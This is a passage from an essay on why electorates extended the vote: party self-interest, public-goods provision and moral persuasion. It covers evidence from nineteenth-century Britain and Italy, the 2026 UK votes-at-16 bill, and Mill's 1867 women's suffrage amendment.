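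The Conservatives lost in 1868, so extending the vote did not immediately bring them the victory they wanted, but they may still have expected it to. Parties sometimes misjudge how new voters will vote. Argentina's conservatives introduced universal male suffrage and compulsory voting in 1912, then lost the presidency in 1916 to the Radical party's candidate, Hipólito Yrigoyen.

The borough figures are also less damaging than they look, because seats decide elections. A borough that elected two members with 1,000 voters still elected two with 2,450. If the Conservatives were going to lose there anyway, the extra voters didn't lose them any seats. Moving seats from the counties to the growing towns would have hurt them much more, and Disraeli kept that to a minimum. Acemoglu and Robinson call this his one triumph in 1867, which fits Cowling's reading well.

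Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that both parties thought popular pressure made some extension inevitable, and that each tried to shape it to its own advantage. They see the same pattern in Sweden, where a Liberal government fell in 1906 after failing to pass universal male suffrage. The Conservatives who replaced it passed a reform that gave all men the vote for one chamber but let the rich keep extra votes for the other. On this view, reform happened because of unrest, and party rivalry determined its form. This is a more modest claim than the party account makes, since a party trying to limit the damage does not expect the new voters to help it.

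Llavador and Oxoby can easily answer the point about 1868, because parties in their model care about policy. The content of the Act is a bigger problem for them. The landowners' party in their model never extends the vote partway, and extends it only to bring in farm workers. Llavador and Oxoby count Britain as fully consistent with their theory, but the landowners' party admitted the town workers in 1867 and the Liberals admitted the farm labourers in 1884, so neither reform came from the party their theory predicts.

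### Who gained from Italy's reform of 1912

Italy's 1912 reform provides a better measure of what new voters do for the party that admits them, because it changed the electorate but not the electoral system. The prime minister, Giovanni Giolitti, was a moderate progressive close to northern industrialists. His law gave the vote to all men over 30, including those who could not read, and the electorate grew from just under 3 million to 8.65 million. The growth was very uneven across districts. In Regalbuto, in Sicily, the number of voters rose from 2,145 to 16,704, while in one Milan district it rose only from 8,493 to 10,702. Larcinese (2023), in *Enfranchisement and Representation*, used such differences across 508 districts to estimate how the new voters changed the results between the 1909 and 1913 elections.

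Historians still argue about why Giolitti extended the vote. Fear of revolution is an unlikely motive, since strikes had declined and moderates led the left-wing parties. He may have hoped for a majority further to the left that would pass his social reforms. He may also have thought that universal suffrage was coming anyway and preferred to introduce it himself, with district boundaries that over-represented the conservative countryside. A sincere change of mind is harder to believe, because two years earlier he had said that Italy should reach universal suffrage by teaching everyone to read.

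Most commentators expected the left to benefit. But a writer in the review *Nuova Antologia*, quoted by Larcinese (2011) in an earlier draft of the same study, pointed out that only about 80 districts were mainly urban while 428 were rural, so the conservatives might win overall. The Socialists also had doubts. Their leaders came from northern towns, where many workers already had the vote, and they did not trust the peasants. Gaetano Salvemini, a Socialist who had campaigned for universal suffrage, compared the reform to being served lunch at eight in the morning.

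The new voters were more left-wing than the old ones. By Larcinese's lowest estimate, the reform increased the left's vote share by about 11 percentage points more in a district like Regalbuto than in the Milan district. But the Socialists, Republicans and Radicals won no extra seats from these votes, and their sitting members were somewhat more likely to lose where there were many new voters. Aristocrats and the rest of the traditional elite kept their share of parliament.

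Larcinese traces this to what conservatives did in closely contested districts. Newspapers reported 338 episodes of political violence during the 1913 campaign, compared with 121 in 1909. In some places armed groups kept left-wing voters from the polls while the police looked on. The Catholic Electoral Union also made a secret pact with conservative candidates, who promised to defend religious teaching in schools and oppose divorce. In return, the Vatican lifted its ban on Catholics taking part in politics in more than two thirds of the districts. The left did almost 8 points worse in districts where a candidate had joined the pact than in similar districts where none had. These estimates are less secure than the main result, since neither the violence nor the pact was randomly distributed across districts.

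The established politicians therefore lost nothing in 1913, and the Catholic organisers gained 228 members of parliament who were indebted to them. This lasted only until the next election, in 1919, which the left won under a new electoral system. But the 1913 result weakens any argument that a party cannot have acted from self-interest if the people it enfranchised mostly voted against it, because Giolitti's allies enfranchised voters who leaned towards their opponents and still kept their seats.

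### Votes at 16 in the United Kingdom

The British government is trying to extend the franchise again. Its Representation of the People Bill would lower the voting age from 18 to 16 for all UK elections and let people register from the age of 14. The House of Commons passed the bill at third reading on 2 September 2026 (Ayes and Noes, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026). It was not yet law on 24 November, when the House of Lords was still debating it in committee (BOVF, *Overseas voting debated in the House of Lords*, 2026).

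The parties have divided much as the party account predicts. Labour promised votes at 16 in its 2024 manifesto, and the Liberal Democrats, the Greens and the Scottish National Party also support the change. The Conservatives and Reform UK oppose it. Lord Udny-Lister, a Conservative, has proposed amendments to the *Representation of the People Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) to keep the voting age at 18 or to hold a referendum. *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age* (Llewelyn, 2026) reports that the government was accused of "gerrymandering the franchise" during the committee debate in early November.

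The government gives a different reason. *Votes at 16* (2026), a policy summary from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, calls the change "only right and fair" because today's decisions will affect young people for the rest of their lives, and adds that early voting builds a lasting habit. Politicians who wanted the extra votes would say the same thing, so the stated reason doesn't show whether the government wanted them.

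The likely gain to Labour is a better guide, and it is small. In July 2025 the polling firm Merlin Strategy asked 500 people aged 16 and 17 for ITV News how they would vote. Labour had 33 per cent, Reform UK 20, the Greens 18, the Liberal Democrats 12 and the Conservatives 10. Labour's support was about ten points higher in this group than among voters as a whole. If half of the country's roughly 1.5 million people of that age voted, they would add 750,000 votes to the nearly 29 million cast in 2024, and the ten-point difference would raise Labour's national share by about a quarter of a point. That could decide a few close seats. But the poll was small, and teenagers' loyalties may well change before the next general election.

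The assumed turnout may be too low. The Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Votes at 16* (2026), which argues for the change, reports that people who can first vote at 16 or 17 tend to vote at higher rates than those who have to wait until 18, probably because most of them still live at home. But even if all 16- and 17-year-olds voted, Labour would gain only about half a point.

Scotland fits the party account less well. People aged 16 and 17 voted in Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, and the following year the Scottish Parliament voted unanimously to let that age group vote in its elections. The Scottish Conservatives supported the change, although they had no obvious reason to expect much support from teenagers.

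## Votes granted to get better government

Lizzeri and Persico's explanation works even if the new voters favour neither party and threaten nobody. Existing voters admit them because a larger electorate is harder to win with favours, so politicians compete by offering services everyone can use.

### A country of 120 people

Suppose a country has 120 people with one unit of money each, and 60 of them can vote. The government can take all 120 units and spend them either on sewers worth 3 units to every inhabitant or on targeted transfers, meaning money, jobs or favours for voters of its choice.

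Two parties compete for votes, and the second announces its programme after hearing the first. The first party promises sewers, because if it promised favours, the second could drop a few of the recipients and use the savings to outbid it for all the others. The second party then offers slightly more than 3 each to as many voters as its budget allows, which is almost 40 of the 60 old voters, and nothing to anyone else. With about two thirds of the vote, the second party wins, and the country gets no sewers. The old voters receive an average of 2 each.

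If all 120 people can vote, the same money still buys 40 votes, but that is now only a third of the total. The second party does better by promising sewers too, which splits the vote evenly. Whichever party wins builds the sewers, and each of the 60 old voters receives 3. Twenty of them gain from the reform and none loses. If the old voters cannot tell beforehand who would be among the favoured 40, all 60 have a reason to support the reform.

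In the general case, let G be the value of the sewers to each person and s the share of the population that can vote. Favours worth G each can reach 1/G of the population, which is 1/(sG) of the voters. They stop winning elections when this is less than half, or when

s > 2/G

If G is 3, the threshold is two thirds of the population, or 80 voters out of 120.

| People who can vote | Share of votes that favours can buy | What the winner provides | Average for an old voter |
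|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 67% | Favours | 2 |
| 72 | 56% | Favours | 1.67 |
| 90 | 44% | Sewers | 3 |
| 120 | 33% | Sewers | 3 |

A small extension, to 72 voters, leaves the existing voters worse off than no extension, because the newcomers take some of the favours and politicians behave as they did before. Existing voters should therefore want either to pass the threshold in one step or to keep the franchise as it is. Once past the threshold, they have no reason to admit anyone else.

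This works only if the new voters respond to what politicians offer. If the 60 new voters chose at random, the party offering favours would win 40 of the old votes and about 30 of the new ones. With about 70 of the 120 votes, it would still win, and the country would still have no sewers.

The argument also requires G to be between 2 and 4. Below 2, politicians offer favours even when everyone votes. Above 4, favours cannot win over half of the original 60 voters, so politicians already offer sewers and those voters gain nothing from reform. If there is no worthwhile service to provide, politicians can offer only favours, and Lizzeri and Persico prove that the whole elite then opposes reform.

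### Why a neglected majority cannot stop the favours

Most voters receive favours in the example, but in Lizzeri and Persico's full model most may receive none. They put up with this because they also have party loyalties, based for instance on religion or foreign policy. Parties spend their money on the voters who are easiest to win over rather than on loyal ones.

A simplified version has 24 floating voters and 36 loyal ones. Each extra pound a voter receives raises a party's chance of winning that vote by 3 in 1,000 if the voter is floating and 1 in 1,000 if the voter is loyal. Spending another pound on sewers gives every voter a benefit worth b pounds. This gains the party 108b thousandths of a vote (24 × 3b + 36 × 1b), while giving the pound to one floating voter gains it 3 thousandths. Parties therefore stop building once b falls to 3/108 of a pound, or 2.8 pence. The 60 voters together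 would gain from more building until b fell to 1/60 of a pound, or 1.7 pence.

Suppose 60 new voters join, all responding as weakly as the loyal ones. The figure of 108 rises to 168, and parties continue building until b is 1.8 pence. The 36 loyal voters gain, because they never received favours. The 24 floating voters lose, so the reform has a majority of three to two but not unanimous support. In this version sewers can vary in size, and each extension of the vote enlarges them. The majority therefore prefers large extensions to small ones, and the two-thirds limit no longer applies.

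Even if most voters want the reform, they may struggle to get it onto a party's programme, because it mainly benefits the voters whom parties have least reason to court. The majority could pass it in a referendum, but at an election they might have to support a party they dislike to get it. Lizzeri and Persico find that reform can still win if the public good is valuable enough and voters care enough about the future.

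These results depend on the newcomers being harder to win with money than the old floating voters. If ten people joined who responded three times as strongly as floating voters, parties would give the favours to them and stop building when b was still 4.5 pence, so the country would have smaller sewers than before the reform. Lizzeri and Persico think excluded people usually respond less, because turnout and other political activity increase with education and income. But they acknowledge that an extra pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. An elite free to choose its new voters would therefore prefer the better-off, which fits the Reform Act of 1832 better than the Act of 1867.

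### Sewers, cholera and the British town

British towns badly needed sewers. Manchester's population grew by 47 per cent in the 1820s and Bradford's by 78 per cent. Life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years in the 1830s, a quarter lower than in the previous decade and more than ten years below the national figure. Cholera, which had already struck in 1831–32, killed another 62,000 people in 1848–49.

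Money gave the middle class only limited protection from disease. William Farr, who compiled the official statistics on deaths, wrote in 1838 that epidemics from the East End of London "travel to the west and prove fatal". Doctors did not yet know about germs and mostly blamed foul air, but this theory gave the middle class just as good a reason to want drains.

The old town corporations were unlikely to build them. Many of their councils chose their own members, let land to them cheaply and spent the town's income on feasts. One Cambridge councillor openly defended using the corporation's property for private profit. In 1835 the Municipal Corporations Act let ratepayers, the people who paid the local property tax, elect three quarters of each council. Sir Robert Peel, the Conservative leader, used reasoning very close to the model's when he told the Commons that if he belonged to a corporation,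 he would have a "direct, personal, pecuniary interest" in seeing its money go to public purposes rather than electioneering.

Peel was talking about town councils, but the Act of 1832 concerned Parliament. Lizzeri and Persico argue that politicians saw municipal and parliamentary reform as one project. They quote Joseph Parkes, secretary of the commission that investigated the corporations, who called municipal reform "the steam engine for the Mill built by Parliamentary Reform". Parkes wrote this in 1835, so it is weak evidence of what members of Parliament wanted three years earlier.

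A speech that Lord John Russell gave in 1822 is better evidence, because it came before the reform. Russell had counted how members voted on spending that he considered wasteful. One of the 20 members from boroughs with fewer than 500 people had opposed it, compared with 66 of the 113 from boroughs with more than 5,000. He complained that members for tiny boroughs traded their support to the government for patronage. The public-goods account requires that reformers wanted both to stop such waste and to spend more on common services. Russell wanted to stop the waste, but a wish for more spending on common services is harder to find in the parliamentary debates before 1832. The cholera epidemic cannot have started the reform, because Earl Grey had already promised it in November 1830.

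Before the 1832 Reform Act, someone who had voted Tory at one election was almost as likely to vote Whig as Tory at the next. Some voters openly declared their loyalty to "Mr Most", the candidate who paid the highest bribe. After the Act, voters increasingly stayed with one party. Lizzeri and Persico take this as a sign that politicians were relying less on favours and more on programmes, although bribery remained common for another half-century.

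Public spending also moved in the direction they expect, though slowly. Local government's share of all government spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. Total government spending, apart from wars, did not grow relative to the economy. Spending on poor relief fell from 2 per cent of GDP in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century, although the threat account predicts more redistribution. *Suffering from Suffrage* (Andersen, Jensen and Rasmussen, 2021) found that England was not unusual in this. In countries where the state already ran a system of poor relief, extending the vote at first reduced social spending.

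The timing of the growth in public services is a problem for the theory. Social, economic and environmental services made up 18 per cent of government spending in 1790. Their share was the same in 1840, eight years after the Reform Act, but had reached 35 per cent by 1890. Local authorities asked the Treasury for £11 million in cheap loans for sanitation between 1848 and 1870, and for £84 million between 1871 and 1897. The surge therefore came after working men got the vote. Some historians think that these men broke the power of the "shopocracy", the shopkeepers on town councils who had refused to spend. If so, middle-class voters had held back the services that, under the theory, they should have brought about.

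Parliament was much less willing to share control of poor relief. In some parishes, crowds of poor people had been able to attend the meetings that set spending on it. Laws of 1818–19 and 1834 gave wealthier residents up to six votes each on these decisions. People who received relief could not vote in parliamentary or municipal elections. Lizzeri and Persico argue that the elite was willing to share power over drains, which benefited everyone, but not over payments to the poor. The extra votes are also evidence against the persuasion account, because an elite that had come to believe in equal votes would not have given property owners more of them.

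### What poorer ratepayers did with the vote

In *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England*, the economist Jonathan Chapman (2024) used the accounts of 150 towns in England and Wales from 1867 to 1900 to check whether wider voting led to more spending on public services. The town councils paid for water, sewers and streets, mainly out of a local property tax, and had no power to spend money on schools or poor relief.

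The right to vote in council elections varied greatly between towns, even though the same national law applied to all of them. Many poor tenants paid the property tax through their landlords, and it was unclear whether this entitled them to vote. The local officials who decided were independent of the councils that set the budgets, so Chapman could study changes in the franchise that the councils had not chosen. He compared each town with itself over time, allowing for national trends, population growth and overcrowding.

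Taxes and spending rose with the share of adult men who could vote until it reached about half, then declined. Tax receipts fell by as much as 15 per cent of the typical town's level, and spending by as much as 25 per cent. Chapman then looked at reforms between 1869 and 1878 that shortened the residence requirement and gave tenants who paid through their landlords a clear right to vote. Taxes and spending grew more slowly in towns where these reforms increased the poor's share of the electorate than in other towns.

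Chapman's explanation is that poor people needed the money for food and rent. A council could tax property only at a flat rate and could not hand the proceeds to the poor. A labourer who voted for better drains was therefore voting to have less to live on. In an illustration from Chapman (2018), in *Democratic reform and opposition to government expenditure*, a person needs an income of 1 to survive, and wellbeing is

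½√(c − 1) + √g

where c is what the person has left after tax and g is public spending per head. If the average income is 2, someone with an income of y wants a tax rate of

t = 8(y − 1) / (y² + 8y)

| Income | Preferred tax rate |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 28% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 27% |

These rates are far too high for a Victorian town, so only the pattern matters. The poorest want low taxes because they can barely afford to live. The richest want low taxes because a flat rate makes them pay much more for the same drains. People in the middle want the town to spend the most.

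The pattern implies that giving power to the poor should have different effects in different towns. If a voter with an income of 1.5 takes over from one with an income of 4, the tax falls from 50 per cent to 28, but it hardly changes if the same voter takes over from someone with an income of 20.

Chapman tested this with the Local Government Act of 1894, using 441 towns of broadly similar size and wealth. Before the Act, a wealthy resident in 321 of these towns could have up to twelve votes, and voting was not secret. The Act gave those towns one vote per household and a secret ballot. The other 120 already had both. To measure who had been in charge, he used the 1881 census, counting households with one servant as middle-class and those with more than one as upper-class.

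Where the middle class had dominated, the reform reduced spending by almost 20 per cent of the average for all the towns. Where the upper class had dominated, he found no clear effect. The gap widened over several years, which suggests that the new voters were mainly preventing new projects. The Act introduced equal votes and the secret ballot together, so the study does not show which mattered more. But an earlier council election supports the explanation. In Toxteth, Liverpool, in 1877, a council that favoured higher spending won against the wishes of most voters because the wealthy had extra votes.

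In an earlier study of about 75 boroughs, *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise* (2008), Aidt, Daunton and Dutta found the opposite pattern. Spending fell as the electorate grew to 40 per cent of adult men, then rose as it grew further. They attribute the fall to lower-middle-class ratepayers, known at the time as "economists", who resisted the public works planned by the wealthier "sanitarists". This fits the historians' accounts of the shopocracy. Chapman repeated the analysis and concluded that the two studies disagree because his data cover more towns and years. His result is probably more reliable, since the earlier study had spending figures for only three years. In both studies, new voters sometimes cut spending on public health, even in towns that badly needed it.

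Who pays for public works also matters. In a study of London, Aidt found that when only local taxpayers could vote, councils tended to cut taxes in election years. When all adult residents could vote, councils increased spending on construction instead. Poor voters may therefore support public works if someone else pays for them.

### How much of the theory survives

Chapman concludes that demand for more public spending, whether from the middle class or the poor, cannot explain why the vote was extended in this setting. He suggests that the rich may have wanted the poor as allies against the public spending the middle class wanted, and gives Disraeli's support for the Act of 1867 as an example. This explanation would be a form of the party account.

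This conclusion goes further than his evidence. His data begin in 1867, so they cannot show what politicians expected in 1832. They also support part of Lizzeri and Persico's argument, because spending rose as the vote spread from the rich to the middle class. If the same pattern applied to Parliament, the theory would fit the Act of 1832 and perhaps that of 1867, but not the Act of 1884, which gave the vote to about 60 per cent of men.

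Lizzeri and Persico could also reply that existing voters wanted less waste, and that a council could provide better services while spending less. The evidence from 1894 makes this hard to defend, because the reform also reduced councils' outstanding loans in the middle-class towns. Chapman uses these loans to measure how much infrastructure councils had built. The new voters therefore got lower taxes and fewer waterworks and sewers.

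The 1894 Act also ended property owners' extra votes in elections to the boards that ran poor relief. In *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2020), Chapman found that after this reform, redistribution increased more in more unequal districts. Poor voters who opposed paying for drains could still want more help for the poor. Elites may have found it easier to share the vote for Parliament in 1832 because they could keep control of poor relief. In 1834, Parliament strengthened property owners' control of it, and they kept their extra votes until 1894.

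## Votes granted because exclusion came to seem wrong

In the accounts so far, existing voters share the vote because they expect something in return. In the persuasion account, a change in how they see the exclusion or the people excluded is enough. Someone may show them that the exclusion contradicts a principle they already hold. They may have a wife or daughter among the excluded. They may feel ashamed of how the exclusion makes them look. Or a petition may show them that the excluded want the vote far more than voters had supposed.

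Women in the 1860s are a better test of this than working men, since nobody expected them to start a revolution.

### Mill's amendment of May 1867

On 20 May 1867, during the debates on the Second Reform Act, the philosopher John Stuart Mill, then Liberal MP for Westminster, asked the House of Commons to give some women the vote. The government's bill gave the vote to every "man" who met its property qualification, and Mill proposed changing the word to "person". This would have included widows and unmarried women who were householders, but not wives.

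Mill took his main principle from the Liberal leader, William Gladstone, who had said that anyone refusing a person the vote must show either that the person is unfit or that the public would be in danger. In the debate (Hansard, *HC Deb 20 May 1867 vol 187 cc779-852*), Mill argued that neither was true of women. He said many ran estates or businesses, and nobody believed they would overturn the state. He added that the constitution was supposed to tie representation to taxation, and that a woman with property paid the same taxes as a man with property.

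He did not claim that anyone has an abstract right to vote. He said that justice forbids Parliament to withhold from one person, without a reason, what it gives to another. The Marquis de Condorcet had made a similar argument in France in 1785. *Conquered or Granted?* quotes him as saying that men have political rights because they are reasonable beings, not because they are male, and that women are reasonable too. Condorcet accepted property qualifications, so he was only asking others who supported them to be consistent.

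Mill then answered the usual objections. He argued that if politics distracted women from their duties, it should also distract men, yet voters were not known to be worse merchants or doctors than other men. If fathers and husbands already represented women, he said, then employers already represented their workers. He asked for a count of the women beaten or kicked to death each year by their "male protectors", alongside the sentences the men received. To members who thought women had enough indirect influence, he replied that the rich had it too, and nobody proposed to take away their votes.

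He also told the House that he had no threat to offer. Women did not "hold great meetings in the Parks", as the men of the Reform League did. He said that smaller grievances than women's had caused revolutions, and that members ought not to take advantage of feeling safe.

The replies were weak. E. K. Karslake, the member for Colchester, argued mostly against votes for wives, which Mill had not proposed. Samuel Laing, the member for Wick, said that logic played a small part in politics. He claimed that nine out of ten men, and as many women, felt instinctively that Mill was wrong, and he preferred their instinct to Mill's logic even if they could not give a single argument for it. When Sir George Bowyer, who supported Mill, reminded Gladstone of his principle, Gladstone called out "No, no!" and then voted against the amendment. A listener can always respond to an argument from consistency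 this way, by qualifying the principle instead of accepting the conclusion.

The House voted by 196 to 73 to keep the word "man". Rix (2025), in *‘The only really important public service I performed’*, finds that most of Mill's supporters were Liberals and only about a dozen were Conservatives. Mill had said in a speech in July 1866 (Hansard, *HC Deb 17 July 1866 vol 184 cc996-8*) that Conservatives expected votes for women to help their own side, and that one of them had jokingly advised him to drop the idea for that reason. Most of the support therefore came from the party that expected to lose by the change, which counts against the party account. However, members risked little by voting for an amendment that was likely to fail.

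At least one member seems to have changed his vote because of the debate. George Denman said that he had arrived undecided and would follow Mill unless he heard better arguments on the other side. But he also had another motive, since he was annoyed that Benjamin Disraeli had answered his question about the wording of the bill with a joke at his expense. The Radical John Bright voted with Mill, although ten days earlier he had been, in Mill's words, "decidedly against us", and in 1876 he voted against women's suffrage. Another supporter, Henry Fawcett, predicted success within ten years, but women waited 51.

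Mill's arguments persuaded about a quarter of the MPs who voted. The same Parliament gave the vote to working men, who had been demonstrating and who had less property than many of the women it refused.

### What petitions could prove

Karslake cited as evidence that not one lady in Essex had asked him to support Mill. Mill had expected this argument. In May 1866 he had encouraged Caroline Liddell to draft a petition, because opponents kept saying that women did not care enough about the vote to ask for it. He was willing to present a petition with only 100 signatures, but a group of women reportedly collected about 1,500 within a fortnight (Rix, 2025, *‘The first humble beginnings of an agitation’*). The exact count is uncertain, as the organisers recorded 1,499 names and a Commons committee counted 1,521, according to UK Parliament's *Presenting the petition*. More petitions followed in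 spring 1867, including one from Manchester with 3,161 signatures.

A petition with a few thousand names could show that some women wanted the vote, but not that most did. Mill gave two answers. First, he said women had learnt to make "a virtue of necessity", so a man who questioned the ladies of his own family would not hear what they really thought. Second, a woman who did not want the vote need not use it, so offering it to her would do little harm, while women who wanted it would lose a great deal if Parliament refused. A petition therefore did not have to prove that most women agreed with it.

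The women's petitions are unusually good evidence of what the petitioners wanted, because there was no threat behind them. The 1831 reform petitions are harder to interpret because they came at a time of riots.

### Husbands and fathers

Several of Mill's supporters had close ties to the women who petitioned. Clementia Taylor, the wife of one of them, collated the signatures at her London home. Viscount Amberley's wife had signed. Less than a month before the debate, Fawcett had married Millicent Garrett, who later led the largest organisation of moderate suffragists. The couples may have agreed before they married, so these ties don't show that the wives persuaded their husbands. Fawcett told the House that he had thought about the question for years and had learnt his politics from Mill.

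Economists have studied the effect of family ties in a related case. Under English common law, which most American states inherited, a husband controlled his wife's property and earnings. During the nineteenth century, legislatures elected only by men gave wives much of this control. The two main explanations concern property and family law, not votes. Doepke and Tertilt (2009) state in *Women's Liberation* that they do not consider political rights.

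In Doepke and Tertilt's model, a man wants his own wife to have no rights but wants other men's wives to have them, partly because some of those wives are his daughters and partly because his children will marry other people's children. Doepke and Tertilt assume that mothers care more than fathers about their children's welfare, so when wives have more say, children get more schooling and make better husbands and wives. But a law that gives other men's wives rights must also apply to his own. When schooling brings little benefit, he prefers to keep his power. As schooling becomes more valuable, he eventually gains more as a father than he loses as a husband, and he votes for reform.

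The dates fit reasonably well. In England, the share of children aged 5 to 14 who attended school rose from under 10 per cent in 1850 to about 70 per cent by the end of the century. Parliament passed the first Married Women's Property Act in 1870 and extended it in 1882. The public argument changed too. The share of articles mentioning women's rights in *The Times* that also mentioned education rose from 23 per cent in 1840–69 to 41 per cent in 1870–99.

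Fernández (2014), in *Women's rights and development*, explains the same reforms by rising wealth and falling family size rather than by schooling. As families become richer and have fewer children, the old law frustrates fathers more, because a daughter's share of the inheritance goes to her husband. Suppose a father leaves £1,200, divided equally among his children, and a daughter's husband allows her £50 whatever the size of her share. If there are six children, each share is £200, and a daughter has £150 less to spend than her brother. If there are two, each share is £600, and the gap is £550.

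Fernández tested this on American states between 1850 and 1920 and found that states with larger families reformed later. Wealth made no consistent difference. Doepke and Tertilt's argument suggests that states that made schooling compulsory early would also have given wives property rights early, but she found that they did not. Her own result does not prove that smaller families caused the reforms. If wives with more power choose to have fewer children, as Doepke and Tertilt expect, the reforms may partly have caused the smaller families.

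There is some direct evidence that politicians thought as fathers. *Women's Rights and Development* (Fernández 2011), an earlier version of the same study, cites a history of the reform in New York, which found that the bill was sure to pass only once conservatives saw benefits for their own wives and daughters. It also cites a study of the US Congress in 1997–98, which found that among representatives with the same number of children, those with more daughters voted more liberally on women's issues.

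Mill's speech contains a good objection to both models. Rich fathers in England did not need a new law because they could protect a daughter's property with a marriage settlement, which Mill said they "invariably" did. He asked why they would not do the same for "the daughters of the poor". If he was right, a father's concern could stop at his own family, and it took an argument to extend that concern to other families.

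A vote also protects a daughter less directly than a property law does. The law itself protects her against a bad husband, while her vote is one among many thousands and protects her only if Parliament then passes better laws. The closest case is the vote for school boards, which women in England had from 1870. Doepke and Tertilt treat this as an extension of women's role in bringing up children, which may be why men granted it so much earlier than the vote for Parliament.

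### Honour and shame

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Honor Code* that moral arguments seldom end an established practice on their own. He studied duelling, foot-binding in China, and the slave trade. In each case, the arguments against the practice were old by the time it ended. In a passage on Barnes & Noble's page for the book, he writes that people did not seem to him to have been "bowled over by new moral arguments". The church had condemned duels fought to settle lawsuits as early as the ninth century, according to his lecture published by the Cosmos Club (2023), yet English aristocrats took up a new kind of duel in the sixteenth.

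Appiah thinks the change was in honour, which he defined for Big Think as an entitlement to respect under some code. People who had known for years that a practice was wrong gave it up when others began to respect them less for it. Hamilton College's *Appiah Addresses Changing Codes of Honor in Levitt Lecture* reports his account of China, where people had long known that footbinding was cruel but turned against it only when they saw how it looked to foreigners.

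Mill tried to produce the same reaction when he said that the figures on murdered wives would make members "hang our heads", if they had any shame. Such an appeal works only if listeners want the respect of someone who disapproves of them. Most members of the Commons in 1867 faced no such disapproval, since women could not vote in any country whose opinion they valued. Even later, other countries' example did not always produce shame. Swiss men rejected women's suffrage in 1959, when French and German women had been voting for years.

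### How much sympathy is enough

A simple condition helps to compare these mechanisms. It is only an illustration. Suppose an incumbent agrees to admit outsiders when

w × b > c

where b is what each outsider gains, c is what incumbents lose for each outsider they admit, and w is the weight the incumbent gives to an outsider's welfare compared with his own. If b is 10 and c is 1, w must exceed 0.1. He need care about outsiders only a tenth as much as he cares about himself.

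Family ties raise w. A petition raises the incumbent's estimate of b. An argument can do either, or it can lower his estimate of c, as Mill hoped when he said that women's votes would not lead to worse laws. Shame works differently, by making the incumbent lose respect if he refuses. If that loss is worth s for every outsider he keeps out, he agrees when w × b + s > c. With w at 0.05, he agrees once s exceeds 0.5. If s is more than 1, he agrees even if he doesn't care about the outsiders at all.

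A voter with a high w may still oppose extending the franchise. Karslake said that the vote would leave women "almost debased or degraded", so he saw b as negative, and caring more about women would have made him refuse more firmly.

The condition is hardest to meet when reform only redistributes money. In the five-person country at the start, the three voters together lose 29 and the two newcomers gain 29. Because b and c are equal, w must exceed 1, which means the old voters would have to care more about the newcomers than about themselves. But reform needs only two of the three votes, and the voter on 30 gains from it anyway. The voter on 60 loses 8, or 4 for each newcomer, while each newcomer gains 14.5 on average. If he ignores the loss to the richest voter, a w of 0.28 is enough to persuade him. Under majority rule, reformers need to persuade only the voters in the middle, who may have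 much less to lose than those at the top.

### Old ideas and late votes

Acemoglu and Robinson think the timing of reform counts against the persuasion account. Rousseau and Paine had readers all over Europe by the early nineteenth century. If their ideas had persuaded elites to extend the vote, it is hard to see why this happened much later in Sweden and Germany than in Britain and France. The dates of reform follow industrialisation, inequality and unrest much more closely than the spread of these ideas. Acemoglu and Robinson add that elites appear to have given way under pressure, which would not have been necessary if they had already changed their minds.

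They make an exception for women in Britain, and attribute their enfranchisement mostly to changing values. Giving women the vote took little from the rich, so c in the condition above was small, and a modest rise in w could be enough to meet it.

The objection from timing also applies to this exception. Condorcet made the case for women in 1785, and Acemoglu and Robinson date the first votes of French women to 1945, 160 years later. They could reply that an argument can be published long before it convinces people, and that attitudes to women changed only in the twentieth century. But a defender of the persuasion account can say the same about working men.

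A better defence is that ideas may have been necessary for reform even if they didn't determine when it happened. Suppose w is 0.2 and b is 10, so that w × b is 2. Reform fails while incumbents expect it to cost them 3 and passes once they expect it to cost 1, so the fall in c determines the year. But if w had been 0.05, w × b would have been 0.5, and reform would have failed even at the lower cost. Similarly, the fathers in Fernández's model always cared about their daughters, and they acted when economic growth and smaller families raised the stakes.

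Mill also believed that social change had to come before political reform. He told the Commons that a "silent domestic revolution" had made husbands and wives companions for the first time, at least among the educated, and that political reforms almost always follow changes of this kind. On his view, Condorcet had been right, but had made his argument before most men lived in a way that made it seem natural.

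This defence makes the persuasion account harder to test. If something else always determines when reform happens, the timing of reform cannot support the persuasion account either. The account would need evidence from places that faced similar pressure but whose incumbents held different beliefs, or from groups that had no means of applying pressure. For working men in 1867, the simplest reading still favours Acemoglu and Robinson, since the Commons had ignored Russell's case for reform until the unrest began.

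### Why speeches are poor evidence of motives

Politicians choose reasons that they think will persuade their listeners. In 1872, a supporter of a women's suffrage bill told the Commons that Parliament never legislated "to establish an abstract right", so he must "give other reasons", according to Hansard. He may have cared only about that right. Mill, too, described his argument as "entirely one of expediency", but he went on to count justice as a kind of expediency. A historian who looked only for the language of rights would overlook that justice may have motivated both men.

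A minister who wants to do what is fair may also talk about danger, because his colleagues respond to it. Earl Grey made his remark about preventing revolution to the House of Lords, whose members had more reason than anyone to fear one. The remark shows what he thought would persuade them, and perhaps also what he believed.

Later policy doesn't reveal motives either. Welfare spending rose in the United States and Switzerland once women could vote, but as Przeworski notes, the men who supported women's suffrage may not have wanted that. A member's voting record over several years is better evidence of motive. Rix counts 19 members who voted with Mill in 1867 and again for a women's suffrage bill in 1870, and they are more likely than Bright to have been convinced.

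## Did fear of unrest move the men who decided?

Speeches are poor evidence of motives, but knowing who was near the unrest may help. If fear increased support for reform, support should have grown most where the violence was nearest. England in 1830–31 is a good test because riots broke out between two general elections and affected some districts much more than others.

### Riots and the election of 1831

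The Swing riots began at Sevenoaks, in Kent, on 3 August 1830. Farm labourers burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and demanded money and food from farmers and clergymen. Farmers and landowners received threatening letters, many in the name of an invented avenger, Captain Swing. The riots peaked in November and ended in the spring of 1831, when Earl Grey's government fought a general election over its reform bill.

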